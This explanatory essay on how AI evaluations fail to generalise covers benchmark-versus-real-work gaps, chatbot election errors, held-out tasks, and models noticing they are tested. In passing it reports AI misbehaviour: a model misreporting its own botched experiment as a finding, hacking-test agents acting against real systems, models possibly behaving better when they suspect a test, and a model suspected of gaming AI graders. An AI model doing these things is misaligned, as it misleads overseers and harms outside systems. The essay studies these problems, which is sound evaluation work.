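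Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost always failed to give the correct answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1% of the time. The confound is serious for small models, but there is little sign of it in the largest one tested. Garcia did not test any commercial models.

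These results concern models that read a finished solution. When Garcia examined models writing their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early, so the reasoning probably contributed to the answers. A model can use its steps to compute an answer while writing and still copy the last line when it reads them back.

Garcia recommends three controls for tests that corrupt reasoning:

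- Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model is just as accurate, its answers can't show which steps it used.
- Check where the reasoning states the answer, and repeat the test without that statement.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, instead of testing only one position.

The most useful way to check a model's explanation of its behaviour is often to change the factor it presented as decisive and see whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes this test. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low. The evaluator raises the income and leaves everything else the same. If the model still rejects the application, income was not the deciding factor, or not the only one. If it now approves the loan, the explanation has passed one test, and the evaluator can then change details absent from the reasoning,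 such as the applicant's name.

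## Checking whether a result holds outside the test

A result can replicate in every rerun and still not apply in the setting people care about. For example, models chosen under one baseline lose accuracy when used under another, and simulated participants can match a human average without behaving like people. In late 2026, evaluators had the same problem with benchmark scores that predicted little about office work, chatbots tested through an interface that voters don't use, and a model that suspected it was being tested.

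### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on this index. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded by hand the models' work on Epoch's own tasks, Fable averaged about 82% and Astra 65%.

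The method comes from an October test summarised in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for its human employees that the work meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model's work scored 100%.

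None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. If the score were the share of tasks done to that standard, Fable and Astra would tie again, at zero. Fable's 17-point lead means that its work needs fewer corrections, which is useful to someone who checks the work but much less useful to someone who hoped to use it unchecked.

Some of the failures would be hard for an automatic grader to catch. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model judge could not safely have replaced the human graders.

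An index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. However, both models scored 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, so models that nearly tie on the index do sometimes tie on work tasks.

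The 17-point difference is uncertain because hand grading limits the number of tasks. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval around a 17-point average from 11 tasks is about 0 to 34 points.

A different sample of work can also change which model ranks first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they found it weak at software engineering. The two rankings could both be right, because Epoch's tasks represent work at one research group, while GDPx deliberately covers fields where its designers expect the best models to matter most.

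Even tests designed to resemble paid work differ greatly. The table compares three that Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Experts in banking, consulting and law | Experts in 44 occupations |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
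| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | A model checks a list of facts | People compare the work with a professional's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

A headline about "real work" could have included either 4% or 74% in the same month. In all three tests, the model receives one prompt and delivers one result, whereas a freelancer normally asks the client questions and revises the work. Brand and Burnham therefore expect progress on these tests to reflect a model's usefulness as an assistant more than its ability to take over a whole job.

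### The test interface and the product

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

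Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets software send prompts straight to the model. A voter uses a finished product, which can add its own instructions, a web search or a link to official information. The same model could therefore give a wrong polling date in the test and a correct one in the product.

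The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors, and the finding applies to ordinary users. The strength of this reply depends on how many questions the nonprofit asked. At an error rate of one third, with 100 separate questions on each interface, the difference in error rates has a 95% margin of error of 13 points, so the results could look comparable even if the safeguards had a sizeable benefit. With 1,000 questions on each, the margin is about 4 points.

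The interface matters even more for ranking the chatbots. If a test reaches one chatbot through its developer interface and another through its website, the difference in their results reflects both the models and the products built around them. An evaluator can separate the two effects by sending the same questions to each chatbot through both interfaces in the same week and recording whether each reply used a web search.

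The result also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so a later test with the same questions would measure a different product.

### When the model notices the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

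This is a problem for any study that uses test behaviour to predict behaviour in use. Let s be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ the rate of some bad behaviour in those cases, and r₀ the rate in the others. The test then measures

rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s = 0.96). It shows the measured behaviour 1% of the time when it suspects a test (r₁) and 20% of the time when it doesn't (r₀). Because the model is unsuspecting in only 4% of test runs, the test gives a rate of about 1.8%, and every rerun will give about the same. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in use is about 19%.

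The few cases in which the model doesn't suspect a test are weak evidence by themselves. A test with 500 cases would contain about 20 of them, and even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behavior in such cases could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). They are also not a random sample, because the model may have failed to suspect a test specifically when the situation was unusual.

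Simple prompts are easy to copy, but the same features make them especially easy for a model to recognise as tests. A short dilemma with no earlier conversation, no irrelevant files and an obvious right choice looks like a test. If the wording is fixed and public, it may also be in later models' training data.

However, the 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. If r₁ and r₀ are equal, the suspicion has no effect on the result. A model can also consider a possibility without concluding that it is true, let alone trying to deceive the evaluator. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that happened in 90% of real conversations, users would mostly see the model's behaviour under suspicion.

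A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also less of a problem for tests of capability, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the model suspected. But suspicion could still lead a model to hide an ability.

Finding few signs that a model suspects a test would not show that the result holds outside it either, because evaluators usually look for suspicion in the model's reasoning, which can leave out what influenced the model, as in Young's tests with hints. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

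To check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, an evaluator could present the same choice twice, once on its own and once with an earlier conversation, ordinary files and a half-finished request. If the rate of suspicion falls from 96% to 40% and the model still behaves the same way, suspicion probably has little effect on its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the cause is less clear, because the added material may have changed the task as well as the suspicion.

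### Held-out tasks

A held-out task is one that the model's developer could not have used in training. Stronger models still need to be tested on such tasks. When the security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5.2 on coding tasks, it removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*).

Keeping tasks secret makes the test harder for others to repeat. The software company Zapier has released 600 tasks from its test of office automation but ranks models on a separate private set, so other teams can check the method but not the ranking. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, a guide to running the public tasks, therefore describes public scores as "directional rather than leaderboard-identical".

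New tasks weaken experimental control because they may be harder than the old ones. If a model scores 80% on public tasks and 70% on new ones, the drop could be due to memorisation of the public tasks or to the difficulty of the new ones. The evaluator can avoid this problem by writing all the tasks together and choosing at random which half to publish. A difference in scores greater than chance would explain then suggests that the model was exposed to the published tasks. Once the private half is no longer in use, the evaluator can publish it so that others can check the old results while the models are still available.

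### Realistic context

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by adding irrelevant files, letting the model browse the web or giving it the tools a worker would have. Each addition brings in something the evaluator doesn't fully control. More than half of GDPval's tasks are research tasks that rely on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that two of the 220 public ones already depended on sources that might no longer be accessible. About 5% had become easier because they ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that is now in the past. Saving copies of the web pages would make the test repeatable but remove the search that made it realistic.

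The tools a model is given can also limit its score. One of the Remote Labor Index's original test environments ran on Linux, where Photoshop does not work, so models had to use less capable programs. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so we can't attribute the rise to the models alone.

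Realism can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Such controls make tests safer but less like the situations they are supposed to represent.

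### Several interfaces

A developer interface lets the evaluator choose the model version, send thousands of identical requests and save every reply. A consumer product usually gives the evaluator less control. It may change without notice, use details from earlier conversations or switch between models, so the evaluator needs to use new accounts and record the date of every reply.

A more controlled test may still not measure what the reader needs to know. OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other developers' models caused harm while operating a computer. To make the comparison fair, it ran them all in the same generic software, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that protect users of its own products. Astra caused harm even less often with such protections on. The generic test is suitable for comparing models, but someone choosing a product to buy needs the results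 with each product's normal protections.

An evaluator seldom needs to run every question through both the developer interface and the product. They can run the full set through the developer interface and a random sample through the product. If the two sets of results agree on the sample, within a margin stated in advance, the full result is a reasonable guide to the product's behavior at that time.

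### Comparison with usage data

Usage data can show whether the questions in a test match the questions people ask. Suppose half of the questions in an election test are about registration, and a model gets 5% of them wrong. The other half are about identity documents, and it gets 25% of those wrong. Its average error rate on the test is 15%. If 90% of voters' questions are about registration and 10% are about identity documents, the same error rates give voters an average of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%.

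Researchers can also base a test's wording on real conversations. AISI's RealityTest checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. AISI based the questions on how users actually ask this, in five languages and in both text and speech. Once the questions are fixed, such a test is as repeatable as any other, though it will become outdated as people's habits change.

Raw usage data allow much less control. People choose which model to use and what to ask it, so a model that gets harder questions may look worse than it is. Outsiders usually can't see the conversations for privacy reasons, and most conversations have no reference answer. Public feedback is easier to find but comes from people who chose to give it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and considers the model highly intelligent but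 poor at working out what users want. Such feedback can't establish how common the problem is, but it gives evaluators a specific fault to test for. Mowshowitz also suspects that the model is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. An evaluator could check this by having people grade a sample of the replies that an AI grader has rated.
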